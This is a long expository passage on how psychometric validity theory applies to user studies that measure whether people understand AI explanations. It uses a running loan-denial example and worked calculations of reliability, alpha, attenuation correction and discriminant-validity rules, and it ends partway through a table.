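# Psychometric validity and the measurement of whether users understand AI explanations

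## What a user study of AI explanations tries to measure

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds explanations of what AI systems do, such as a list of the inputs that mattered to a decision or a heatmap laid over an image. Developers usually claim that people who see such an explanation understand the AI better. To test this claim in a user study, researchers show participants the explanation, collect ratings or test answers, and turn these into a score that they treat as a measure of understanding. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, examines how people interpret scores from school exams and personality questionnaires in the same way, and it has rules for when such interpretations are justified.

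Few papers that claim explainability report a study of this kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a study with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they checked by hand only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases like "user interview", but even a tenfold undercount would leave it at 7%. Many of the evaluations they found amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

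### A loan application

A bank might use a model to decide on loans and send each rejected applicant a notice listing the inputs that counted most against her, such as missed payments and recent credit inquiries. US law requires something similar. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a denial, and these must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so listing "length of residence" is enough. A factor like "age of automobile" must be listed if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

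*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how companies and researchers have proposed algorithmic explanation methods for producing these notices. According to the paper, a notice is partly meant to teach the applicant where her application fell short.

A study could check in several ways whether the applicant learned from the explanation. It could ask her to tick "agree" next to "I understand why the bank turned me down", or to repeat the two reasons. It could also ask her to pick, from several possible changes to her finances, the one that would have got her the loan, or to predict what the model would decide about her neighbour. An applicant could manage some of these and fail at others.

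### The notice, the decision and the model

Users' understanding is hard to measure partly because it could mean understanding the explanation itself, the single decision, or the AI system that made that decision.

A user can understand or misunderstand the explanation itself, which is a text or a picture. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) separates understanding how information is presented from understanding its content. For a credit applicant, this might be the difference between seeing that the longest bar marks the input with the most weight and knowing what a credit inquiry is. Some tests measure only whether users understand the explanation itself. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), 103 participants used one of two versions of an explanation tool for a credit approval system and then took a quiz. The first question was "What did the Credit Approval System decide for John?",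 and participants could give a correct answer, "Denial", by finding the right line on the screen.

Understanding a credit decision takes more than understanding the notice that explains it, because an applicant can understand every word and still work on the wrong thing. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. One proposed way of choosing the reasons divides a joint effect equally, so the first two inputs get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet if the applicant paid down her existing credit and changed nothing else, her score would fall by the full 4, more than correcting either listed item would achieve. *Feature Responsiveness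 Scores* (2024) reports that standard methods in consumer finance can also highlight inputs that the applicant has no way of changing, which may leave her with nothing to work on.

The third object is the model as a whole, or how it treats applicants in general. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of measurement methods, links the question "What did it just do?" to local understanding, of one decision, and "How does it work?" to global understanding, of the whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) raises the possibility that the two draw on different cognitive processes and abilities. If so, a person's score on one would be a poor guide to their score on the other.

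There is some evidence that people understand one thing a study asks about and misunderstand another. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 lay participants explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. One explanation was a chart of how important each input was overall. When a statement concerned what the chart displayed, 68% judged it correctly. When a statement went beyond the chart, for instance that raising two of the inputs would raise the predicted risk, fewer than 39% correctly answered that it could not be inferred from the explanation. A loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), reported users' understanding of the loan attributes, the AI information and the explanations separately. The type of AI assistance made no detectable difference to understanding of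 the loan attributes but did affect understanding of the other two, which a single "understanding" score would have obscured.

### Perceived and demonstrated understanding

Researchers can ask users whether they understand something or test whether they do. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand, usually on a rating scale. Demonstrated understanding is what users can do that requires understanding, such as predicting the AI's decisions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for group recommendations, measured both. Participants rated two statements about their own understanding and answered six questions that the researchers marked for accuracy.

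Ratings are easy to collect and suit some purposes. A bank that wants to know whether rejected applicants feel uninformed should ask them. But ratings are a poor substitute for testing what users understand. *Measures for explainable AI* defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system, and adds that a person can feel satisfied with a piecemeal or flawed picture of it. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants who drew unwarranted conclusions from the importance chart were even more confident in their answers than those who recognized that the chart was inconclusive. Ratings may also reflect trust more than understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust and only modestly with task accuracy.

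*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions can overstate what people understand, because participants may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. A test can also measure an unintended skill. In the credit approval quiz, the researchers let the group with the simpler tool search the web for answers, and many did, so their marks depended partly on how well they searched.

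### How a typical study runs

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed more or less the standard sequence. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and offered £3 for about 20 minutes. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants read the instructions and took a comprehension check, and anyone who failed it twice could not continue.

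The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Everyone saw line charts with a highlighted region, supposedly the part on which an AI had based its classification. The groups differed only in how accurately the highlight marked the part that mattered. Random assignment should make the groups alike, apart from chance, in education, patience and everything else, so the researchers can attribute a difference in average scores to the explanation.

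Participants then predicted the AI's classification for 20 charts, with feedback after each, and for 20 more without feedback. Their score was the proportion correct in the second set, where guessing would give about 50%. Afterward, they rated statements about the explanation in a short survey. Mean scores were 69% for participants with fully accurate highlights and 54% for those whose highlights overlapped the relevant part by 70%.

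Other studies vary this design. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) included a group with no explanation and asked participants to estimate the AI's prediction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) relied on ratings. On a five-point scale, its 128 participants' perceived understanding averaged 3.96 with AI-written explanations and 3.61 without them. For the loan model, a researcher might send the notice to one group and a refusal with no explanation to another, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions on twenty more applications and rate a few statements.

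Whether a gain of 0.35 points is good news depends on what the ratings measure, and a comparison of means cannot settle that.

### From answers to a score

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from answers or behaviour. In psychometrics, such a property is called a construct. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018), a primer for health and social research, explains that questionnaires use several items per construct because each item has some error of its own, which researchers can isolate when there are several items. For example, an applicant may have trouble with the word "inquiries" in one question but not with the other questions.

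Suppose the applicant gets 14 out of 20 predictions right. That is her observed score, X. Classical test theory, the oldest and simplest model of test scores, treats it as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

T is her true score, the average she would get over imagined independent repetitions of the same test. E is random error, such as a lucky guess or a misread line. (The assumptions behind those imagined repetitions are demanding, and it is not obvious that understanding meets them.) If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up across a group of people, so that var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

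reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If scores on the prediction test have a variance of 12 and true scores account for 9 of it, reliability is 0.75 and the remaining quarter of the variance is noise. More noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes a real difference between notices harder to detect.

Since nobody can observe T, researchers have to estimate reliability indirectly. They can give the same people the test twice and correlate the two sets of scores, which yields test-retest reliability. More often they give it once and check whether the items agree with each other, using Cronbach's alpha:

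α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / var(X))

Here k is the number of items and X is the total over all of them. When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger than the sum of the item variances, which raises alpha. If four rating items about the loan notice each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the twelve ordered pairs give the total a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. If the four items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 4, and alpha would be 0. Many researchers accept an alpha above about 0.7.

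Alpha also rises with the number of items. Four more items of the same kind would raise it from 0.8 to 0.89, though the questionnaire would still measure the same thing. The quickest way to get a high alpha is to ask the same question repeatedly in slightly different words. Because alpha is calculated from a single sitting, it doesn't show whether the applicant would score the same next week.

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether the items measure only one thing, which a high alpha does not establish. The analysis uses the correlations among all the items to estimate how many underlying variables, or factors, would account for them. Suppose three items are about whether the notice was clear and three are about whether the bank was fair. If people who agree with one clarity item tend to agree with the other two, and the same is true of fairness, but clarity answers only weakly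 predict fairness answers, the analysis will indicate two factors. It also estimates how strongly each item is related to each factor. Researchers choose the names of the factors, and a factor they label "understanding" is, mathematically, a cluster of items that people answer in similar ways.

### A reliable score of the wrong thing

If a bathroom scale reads 5 kg too high and fifty people are each weighed on it twice, each person's two readings will agree almost perfectly. Reliability will be close to 1, even though every reading is wrong. In X = T + E, the extra 5 kg is part of T rather than the error E, because T is the average over repetitions and the 5 kg is present in every one. The name "true score" is therefore misleading, since T is the score a person would get on average from this instrument, whatever the instrument responds to.

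A scale that always reads 5 kg too high doesn't distort a comparison of two groups, because the error cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The comparison is distorted if only one group is weighed in winter coats. Similarly, suppose half the applicants get a notice with a friendly tone and coloured bars, and the other half get the same content as a plain list. If the friendlier notice makes people rate everything about it a point higher, ratings of "I understand why the bank turned me down" also go up. The items still agree with each other, so alpha stays the same. The assignment was random and the difference between the groups is real, but it reflects how much they liked the notice, and no reliability coefficient would reveal that.

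Any score that researchers read as understanding raises two questions. The first is what a valid measure would have to show. Reliability is not enough, and validity theory, the part of psychometrics concerned with what scores mean, requires further kinds of evidence. The second is whether understanding is stable enough to be measured this way, because a prediction task with feedback also teaches participants about the model. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully accurate highlights was scoring clearly above chance by the seventh practice trial. An applicant who has just predicted the model's decisions on twenty other people may well understand the model in a way she did not when she opened the letter.

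## What validity theory requires of a measure of understanding

Psychologists long judged a test by how well its scores correlated with a criterion, another measure that they already trusted. Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. But most constructs, including understanding, have no gold standard to serve as the criterion, and Bandalos points out that if one existed there might be no need for a new test. A researcher who checks a rating scale of understanding against a quiz therefore still has to show that the quiz is valid.

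### A network of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described how to validate a test without a criterion. They held that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of these laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, and at least some must involve something observable. A test gains support as a measure of the construct when its scores behave as the network predicts.

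In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a test of ambition should have correlated with social class and career aims.

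A network for understanding the loan model could start with a few such predictions. People who understand the model should be better at identifying which change would have got an applicant the loan. People who received an accurate notice should score higher than those who received a bare refusal, and a loan officer who has worked with the model for a year should probably score higher than both groups. Liking the bank should make little difference, so something would be wrong if scores went up whenever the letter opened with an apology.

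Cronbach and Meehl concede that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, so a researcher can always blame the other test. They therefore require researchers to state the network of relationships they expect clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and to give up the claim if negative results keep coming. People who disagree about the construct may still disagree about the evidence. If one researcher takes understanding to mean predicting the model's decisions and another takes it to mean knowing the reasons for them, a result that convinces the first may not convince the second.

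Some of Cronbach and Meehl's advice on studies that bear on such a network runs against common practice. They warn that high internal consistency may lower validity, since items should correlate strongly only if the theory of the construct requires it. Retest stability can likewise count for or against validity, depending on the theory. They also expect scores to overlap between groups that should differ. Churchgoers should have a better opinion of the church than other people on average, but a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would be measuring attendance rather than opinion.

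Cronbach and Meehl thought one of the best informal ways to check what a test measures was to watch people take it. If students make errors on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't necessarily mean they are bad at mathematics.

One of their warnings applies directly to explanation studies. Researchers at the time measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis had shown that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so a high score did not prove that he had read that person well. Tests in which users predict an AI's decisions have the same weakness. If a loan model rejects 14 of the 20 applicants in the test, a user who assumes that banks turn most people down can answer "rejected" every time and get 14 right without ever seeing an explanation.

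Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct, and they showed how to set rough limits. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit, so creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance. A researcher could do the same for a test of understanding, using a vocabulary test instead of the arithmetic test. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

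Researchers can start from a rough measure and use it to develop a better one. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, and now they trust it over their own sense of heat. Users' sense of having understood an explanation could similarly serve as a rough guide for finding a better test, which could later correct that sense.

### One judgement from many kinds of evidence

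Construct validity began as one of four official types of validity, meant for tests without an adequate criterion. According to Bandalos, researchers later treated the types as a checklist, collecting a little evidence of each whether or not it helped explain the scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treated validity as a property of the interpretation of scores rather than of the test, and argued that all of this evidence bears on a single judgement about whether that interpretation, and the actions people base on it, are justified.

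Messick identified two main threats to validity, both present to some degree in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow. A quiz that asks what the system decided for John covers very little of what most people mean by understanding a credit model. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when an applicant knows exactly why the bank refused her but is confused by the word "delinquency" in the question. It can also make a test too easy, as when the correct option is always the longest.

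Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that some teachers want to assess. Similarly, differences in reading ability are a nuisance in an experiment on whether a feature attribution conveys how a model works. But if a bank has to inform the general public, its notice fails when poor readers cannot follow it, and a test of the notice should detect that failure.

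The US testing profession has adopted much of this view. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American associations in education, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for proposed uses. It lists five sources of evidence: the test's content, test takers' response processes, the test's internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it. Researchers need not collect all five for every test. They should break the intended interpretation into separate propositions and support each one, because strong evidence for one does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

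User studies of explanations can often collect evidence on response processes with little effort. A researcher can ask ten participants to think aloud while they predict the model's decisions. If seven of them talk about missed payments and credit history, the score may reflect understanding of the model. If they talk about which answer has come up least often so far, the score doesn't reflect understanding, even if the average is high.

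Consequences are the disputed item on the list. Suppose older applicants do worse than younger ones on a bank's test of how well they understand a notice. If the notice is harder for them to understand, the test has correctly detected a problem with the notice. If they do worse because the test runs on a small phone screen, the scores misrepresent what they understand. AERA, APA and NCME count only the second kind of consequence against validity, because it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that validity now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose, and that the confusion has held back theory and practice.

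### The claim as a chain of inferences

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validation as evaluating an argument. The researcher writes down the steps that lead from people's answers to the conclusion, then looks for evidence where the steps are weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this framework, identifies four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

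In the loan study, scoring turns an applicant's twenty predictions into a mark of 14, which assumes that the answer key records what the model decided. In generalisation, the bank uses the mark to infer how she would do on similar test cases. In extrapolation, it uses the mark to infer what she can do outside the test, such as knowing what to change before she applies again. The implications are what the bank does with the result, perhaps sending the same notice to every rejected applicant for the next five years.

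Cronbach's alpha is evidence only about generalisation. Someone could reliably predict the model's decisions using a rule of thumb that works for most applicants but fails in her own case, and alpha would not reveal this. To support the extrapolation, the researchers would have to show that people with higher marks also choose better changes to their own finances.

A more modest claim requires a shorter chain of inferences. If the bank claims only that applicants feel informed, it can ask them, without having to show that their answers predict their behavior.

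### Understanding as the cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation with other measures is not enough. For example, the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated because the same discharge produces both, but a microphone recording the thunder doesn't measure the brightness of the lightning.

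Borsboom and colleagues therefore want a validation study to examine the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes. For a rating scale, that means finding out what happens between reading "I understand why the bank turned me down" and ticking a box. An applicant might try to recall the reasons, find that she can remember only one, and tick a lower number, in which case her answer depends on her understanding. But if she goes by how smoothly the bank's letter read, her answer depends on how well it was written.

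The requirement that the attribute exists is harder to meet. "Understanding the model" may be a convenient name for several abilities, such as knowing the terms, remembering which inputs matter and working out how they combine. In that case, no single attribute causes the total score. Cronbach and Meehl were less strict and allowed a construct to begin as little more than a summary of behaviours that occur together.

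Cronbach and Meehl would judge some explanation tests differently from Borsboom and colleagues. For example, participants might answer a rating scale for understanding by how fluent the text feels, while their scores still correlate with quiz marks, education and confidence as the researchers predicted. Cronbach and Meehl would count those correlations as support for the scale's validity until someone tested a prediction that separates fluency from understanding, perhaps by giving people a fluent but uninformative notice. Borsboom and colleagues would say the scale was never valid, whatever the researchers had reason to believe.

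A valid test can also produce scores that correlate with nothing. If researchers give a prediction test to a team of engineers who all know the model equally well, the differences between their scores are mostly noise. A researcher who relies on correlations would then have no evidence that the test is valid. It could still be valid on the causal account, because the engineers' scores would differ if their understanding did.

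Validity theorists disagree about whether the way a test is used affects its validity. A bank might give a good test of understanding to rejected applicants and dismiss complaints from everyone who passes. Messick would count the effects of this policy when judging validity, and Kane would treat the step from passing the test to dismissing the complaint as another inference that needs support. Cizek would want a defence of the use, separate from the evidence on what the scores mean. Under the causal definition, the policy is irrelevant to validity, even if it is unfair.

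These accounts differ less from one another than they all do from the approach of a paper that reports only an alpha of 0.85. The causal definition probably better describes what a researcher wants to be true, since a measure of understanding is useless if understanding doesn't affect its scores. But the definition provides no simple way to check this, so researchers mostly depend on predictions, experiments and correlations.

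### Ratings and behaviour in one matrix

The best-known procedure for examining the correlations comes from Campbell and Fiske's (1959) *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They pointed out that every test combines a trait, which it is supposed to measure, with a method, such as a questionnaire or a behavioural task. Scores can vary because of either. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods, using every method for every trait.

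Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. This evidence is stronger when the methods differ more, and agreement between two nearly identical methods is closer to reliability. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure can be told apart from measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure it should differ from. Tests of "social intelligence" failed this way in the 1930s, because their parts correlated with an ordinary mental test about as well as with each other.

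The matrix below shows invented results for 200 people who used the loan model. They rated their understanding and trust on questionnaires. The researchers also tested understanding by forward simulation, in which users predict the AI's output, and measured trust by how often people followed the model's recommendation when it contradicted their first judgement. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

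| Invented data | Understanding, rated | Trust, rated | Understanding, tested | Trust, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, rated | (0.79) | | | |
| Trust, rated | 0.57 | (0.84) | | |
| Understanding, tested | **0.25** | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| Trust, observed | 0.32 | **0.40** | 0.30 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that the bold values should differ from zero and be large enough to justify continuing the analysis. With 200 people, both 0.25 and 0.40 clearly differ from zero. Whether 0.25 is large enough is a matter of judgement, because a correlation of that size means the two measures of understanding share only about 6% of their variance.

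Next, each bold value should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here 0.32 and 0.15. The value for trust (0.40) meets this requirement. The value for understanding does not, because people's ratings of their own understanding correlate better with how often they followed the model (0.32) than with how well they could predict it (0.25). In a sample of 200, a gap that small could easily be chance, so we can conclude only that the study provides no evidence that the rating tracks tested understanding any better than it tracks reliance.

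A measure should also correlate more strongly with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits that use the same method. The rating of understanding fails this requirement badly, since it correlates 0.25 with the prediction test and 0.57 with the rating of trust. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences. In one data set they reproduce, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

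Their last comparison is whether the traits correlate in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Two traits give only one correlation for each combination of methods, so there is no pattern to compare, and we can see only that all four correlations are positive. The researchers would need a third trait, such as satisfaction with the notice, to make this comparison.

Even good measures fail some of these comparisons. In personality ratings that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best then available, people's self-ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of their assertiveness, but 0.48 with the teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. One failed comparison is therefore a weak reason to discard a measure of understanding. The case for discarding it is stronger if it correlates more strongly with trust than with understanding in every comparison.

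### How a shared method imitates agreement

Method variance is variance that scores share because researchers collected them in the same way. For questionnaires, one source is that some people agree with almost any statement.

Suppose understanding and trust are unrelated, and that 30% of the variance in each rating comes from the trait, 50% from the person's readiness to agree, and 20% from noise. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.50. A researcher who hypothesizes that understanding builds trust would see this as confirmation.

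If two different questionnaires about understanding each get 30% of their variance from understanding and 50% from readiness to agree, they will correlate 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. In a paper, this would look like excellent convergent validity, yet most of the correlation comes from readiness to agree. If noise replaced the share from understanding, so that neither questionnaire measured understanding at all, they would still correlate 0.50.

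Suppose a prediction test replaces one of the questionnaires, and understanding accounts for 60% of the test's variance and readiness to agree for none. The test's correlation with the remaining questionnaire is then √(0.30 × 0.60), or about 0.42. This is roughly half the 0.80 correlation between the two questionnaires, but it comes entirely from understanding. A modest correlation between different methods can therefore be better evidence that they measure understanding than a high correlation between measures of the same kind.

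In the invented matrix, ratings of understanding and trust correlate 0.57, but the same two traits correlate only 0.32 and 0.15 when the methods differ, which indicates method variance. Behavioural measures can share a method too. If both tasks use the same twenty loan files, people who read files carefully may score differently from other people on both.

### Correcting for noise

Unreliable measures cannot correlate very highly with anything, so a low correlation between a rating and a test might only mean that both are noisy. Random errors leave the covariance between two measures unchanged but increase the spread of each, and this pulls the correlation toward zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to undo the effect, a calculation now known as the correction for attenuation:

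corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

For the rating and the test of understanding, the corrected correlation is 0.25 / √(0.79 × 0.70), or about 0.34. The denominator, 0.74, is the correlation we would expect from measures this noisy if their true scores agreed perfectly, so noise explains only a little of the disagreement. The same correction raises the correlation between rated understanding and observed trust from 0.32 to 0.42, so the rating still correlates more strongly with trust than with the test.

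The correction can mislead. It enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.12 to 0.38, and after correction it runs from about 0.15 to 0.5, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which may not be true if a tired participant completed both in the same half hour. When researchers underestimate the reliabilities, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 gives 1.10.

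Correcting a correlation for attenuation removes only the effect of random error. A person's readiness to agree with statements is part of her true score on a questionnaire, just as a constant 5 kg error is part of her true score on a faulty bathroom scale. A corrected correlation between two questionnaires therefore still includes any correlation caused by their shared method.

### Telling two questionnaires apart

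Many studies use only questionnaires, so researchers check discriminant validity with statistics calculated from the items, most commonly the Fornell-Larcker rule and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio.

The Fornell-Larcker rule relies on average variance extracted, or AVE. Factor analysis gives each item a loading, λ, which for a questionnaire with one factor per construct is the correlation between the item and its factor. The square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for, and AVE is the average of these shares over the k items:

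AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

The usual minimum for average variance extracted (AVE) is 0.50, which means that the factor accounts for at least half of an item's variance on average. Claes Fornell, a marketing researcher, and David Larcker, an accounting researcher, proposed in 1981 that the AVE of each construct should also exceed its squared correlation with every other construct, so that the construct shares more variance with its own items than with any other construct.

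Suppose the two questionnaires in the invented study have three items each. The understanding items all load 0.75 and the trust items all load 0.80, which gives AVEs of 0.56 and 0.64. The two factors correlate at 0.70, so their squared correlation is 0.49. Both AVEs are larger than that, so the pair passes.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which Jörg Henseler, Christian Ringle and Marko Sarstedt proposed in 2015, uses the correlations between items directly:

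HTMT = average correlation between items of different constructs / √(average correlation among items of A × average correlation among items of B)

In the example, understanding items correlate 0.56 with each other and trust items 0.64, while an understanding item and a trust item correlate 0.42. HTMT is therefore 0.42 / √(0.56 × 0.64) = 0.70. The correlation between the factors is also 0.70, as is the correlation between the two total scores after correction for attenuation (0.57 / √(0.79 × 0.84)). HTMT in effect estimates how strongly the constructs would correlate without noise. Researchers usually want it below 0.85, or below 0.90 if the constructs are close in meaning.

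The two rules can disagree. If the understanding items loaded at only 0.65, their AVE would drop to 0.42 and the pair would fail the Fornell-Larcker rule, although the factors would still correlate 0.70 and HTMT would not change. If instead every item loaded at 0.95, AVE would be 0.90, and the constructs could correlate 0.94 and still pass. Repetitive items can make a questionnaire more likely to pass the Fornell-Larcker rule, just as they can raise alpha.

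Both cut-offs are conventions rather than products of a theory of understanding, and a ratio of 0.84 in a small sample is not meaningfully different from 0.86. The larger problem is that both rules usually compare ratings with other ratings. A pass shows that people answer questions about understanding differently from questions about trust. This is useful evidence about perceived understanding, but it does not show that people who report understanding the model could predict what it does. In the invented study, the questionnaires pass both rules comfortably, but the rating correlates only 0.25 with the test. A failure is also ambiguous, because a tendency to agree with questionnaire items can raise the ratio even when the constructs are distinct.

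### Three uses of a score

Researchers use scores on measures of understanding to rank people, compare explanations, or certify that a particular user has understood. A measure can be good enough for one of these uses but not for the others.

Researchers need to rank users by understanding when they ask, for example, whether users who understand a model better are also better at noticing its mistakes. This requires reliable differences between people's scores and evidence that those differences reflect understanding. People who read well or are good with numbers tend to do better on most tests, and may notice more mistakes for the same reason.

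Ranking also requires invariance across groups, which means that people with equal understanding have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check each question for this by comparing, for example, native and non-native speakers with similar total scores. The two groups should do about equally well, and if non-native speakers do much worse on the question about "credit inquiries", its wording may be at fault.

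Comparing explanations can require much less reliability than ranking people. Suppose everyone who gets notice A has a true score of 12 out of 20 and everyone who gets notice B has a true score of 15, with an error variance of 3 in both groups. All the differences in observed scores within each group are noise, so the reliability within each group is zero and the test cannot be used to rank people in it. But with 100 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the means is √(3/100 + 3/100), or about 0.24, and the true difference of 3 points is about 12 times as large.

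This use requires that the notice affect scores only through understanding. The notice with the friendly tone and coloured bars, which raised every rating by a point, breaks this condition. It also breaks invariance, here across versions of the explanation rather than groups of people, because two applicants with the same understanding give different ratings when they receive different notices. Performance tests can have the same problem. If applicants must name the input with the most weight and only one of the notices lists weights, the test favours that notice whether or not its readers understand the model better.

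Certification asks the most of a single score. A bank might want proof that a loan officer understands the model before it lets her overrule it. The relevant figure is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). With a variance of 12 and a reliability of 0.75, it is 3.46 × 0.5, or about 1.7 points. An officer who scores 14 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from about 11 to 17. If the pass mark is 15, the test can't show which side of it she belongs on. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would still leave a margin of about 2 points either way. (Some newer models estimate the error separately for each level of score.)

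The bank would also have to justify the pass mark. On a test with two possible answers per case, about one in 17 people who guessed every answer would get 14 or more right, and about one in 50 would get 15 or more. Beyond ruling out guessing, the bank would have the harder task of showing that officers who score above the mark overrule the model sensibly and will still be able to do so next month.

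The table below lists eight requirements for a measure of understanding and the uses for which each matters most. A measure does not have to meet all of them. Messick thought validity did not depend on any one form of evidence, as long as defensible convergent and discriminant evidence supported what the scores mean. He also thought researchers should give reasons for whatever they leave out.

| Requirement | What researchers should show | What would count against the measure | Matters most for |
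|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the kind of understanding the study claims to measure, whether of the notice, the decision or the model | Participants can find every answer on the screen | All three uses |
| Response process | People answer by using what they know about the AI, as interviews or think-aloud records can reveal | People go by the tone of the text or give the same answer every time | All three uses |
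| Internal structure | Items group together as the theory predicts, and a total score combines only items that belong together | Clarity and fairness form separate factors, but the researchers add them up | Ranking people |
| Convergence | Scores agree with another measure of the same kind of understanding that uses a different method | A questionnaire agrees only with other questionnaires | Ranking people, certifying a user |
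| Discrimination | Scores correlate less with trust, satisfaction and reading ability than with other measures of understanding | A rating of understanding follows trust more closely than it follows test results | Ranking people, comparing explanations |
| Stability | Scores agree over a period in which people neither learn nor forget, and rise after teaching | Scores change for no apparent reason, or stay the same after teaching that worked | Certifying a user |
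| Invariance across groups | People with equal understanding have the same expected score, whatever their language, age or version of the explanation | One question is much harder for non-native speakers with the same total score | Ranking people, comparing explanations |
| Consequences | Decisions based on the scores have the intended effect, and any harm does not come from flaws in the test | Users who understand the AI fail because of the screen they took the test on | Certifying a user |

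## How understanding is defined and how user studies score it

Researchers have to define understanding before they can check whether a test covers the right kind. Definitions in explainable AI tend to use the word without explaining it. *In Terms of Explainability* compares four definitions of an explanation, none of which is detailed enough to write test questions from. Three describe information that helps someone understand something, and the fourth describes information that makes the thing interpretable.

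### Understanding as a set of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) define understanding by what a person can do. They looked at how philosophers, psychologists and education researchers use the word and found that all three fields tie it to abilities, though not always the same ones. They then sorted the abilities that matter for AI systems into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters fit the loan model just as well.

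| Cluster | What the person can do | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of information refers to | An applicant sees that the longest bar marks the input with the most weight |
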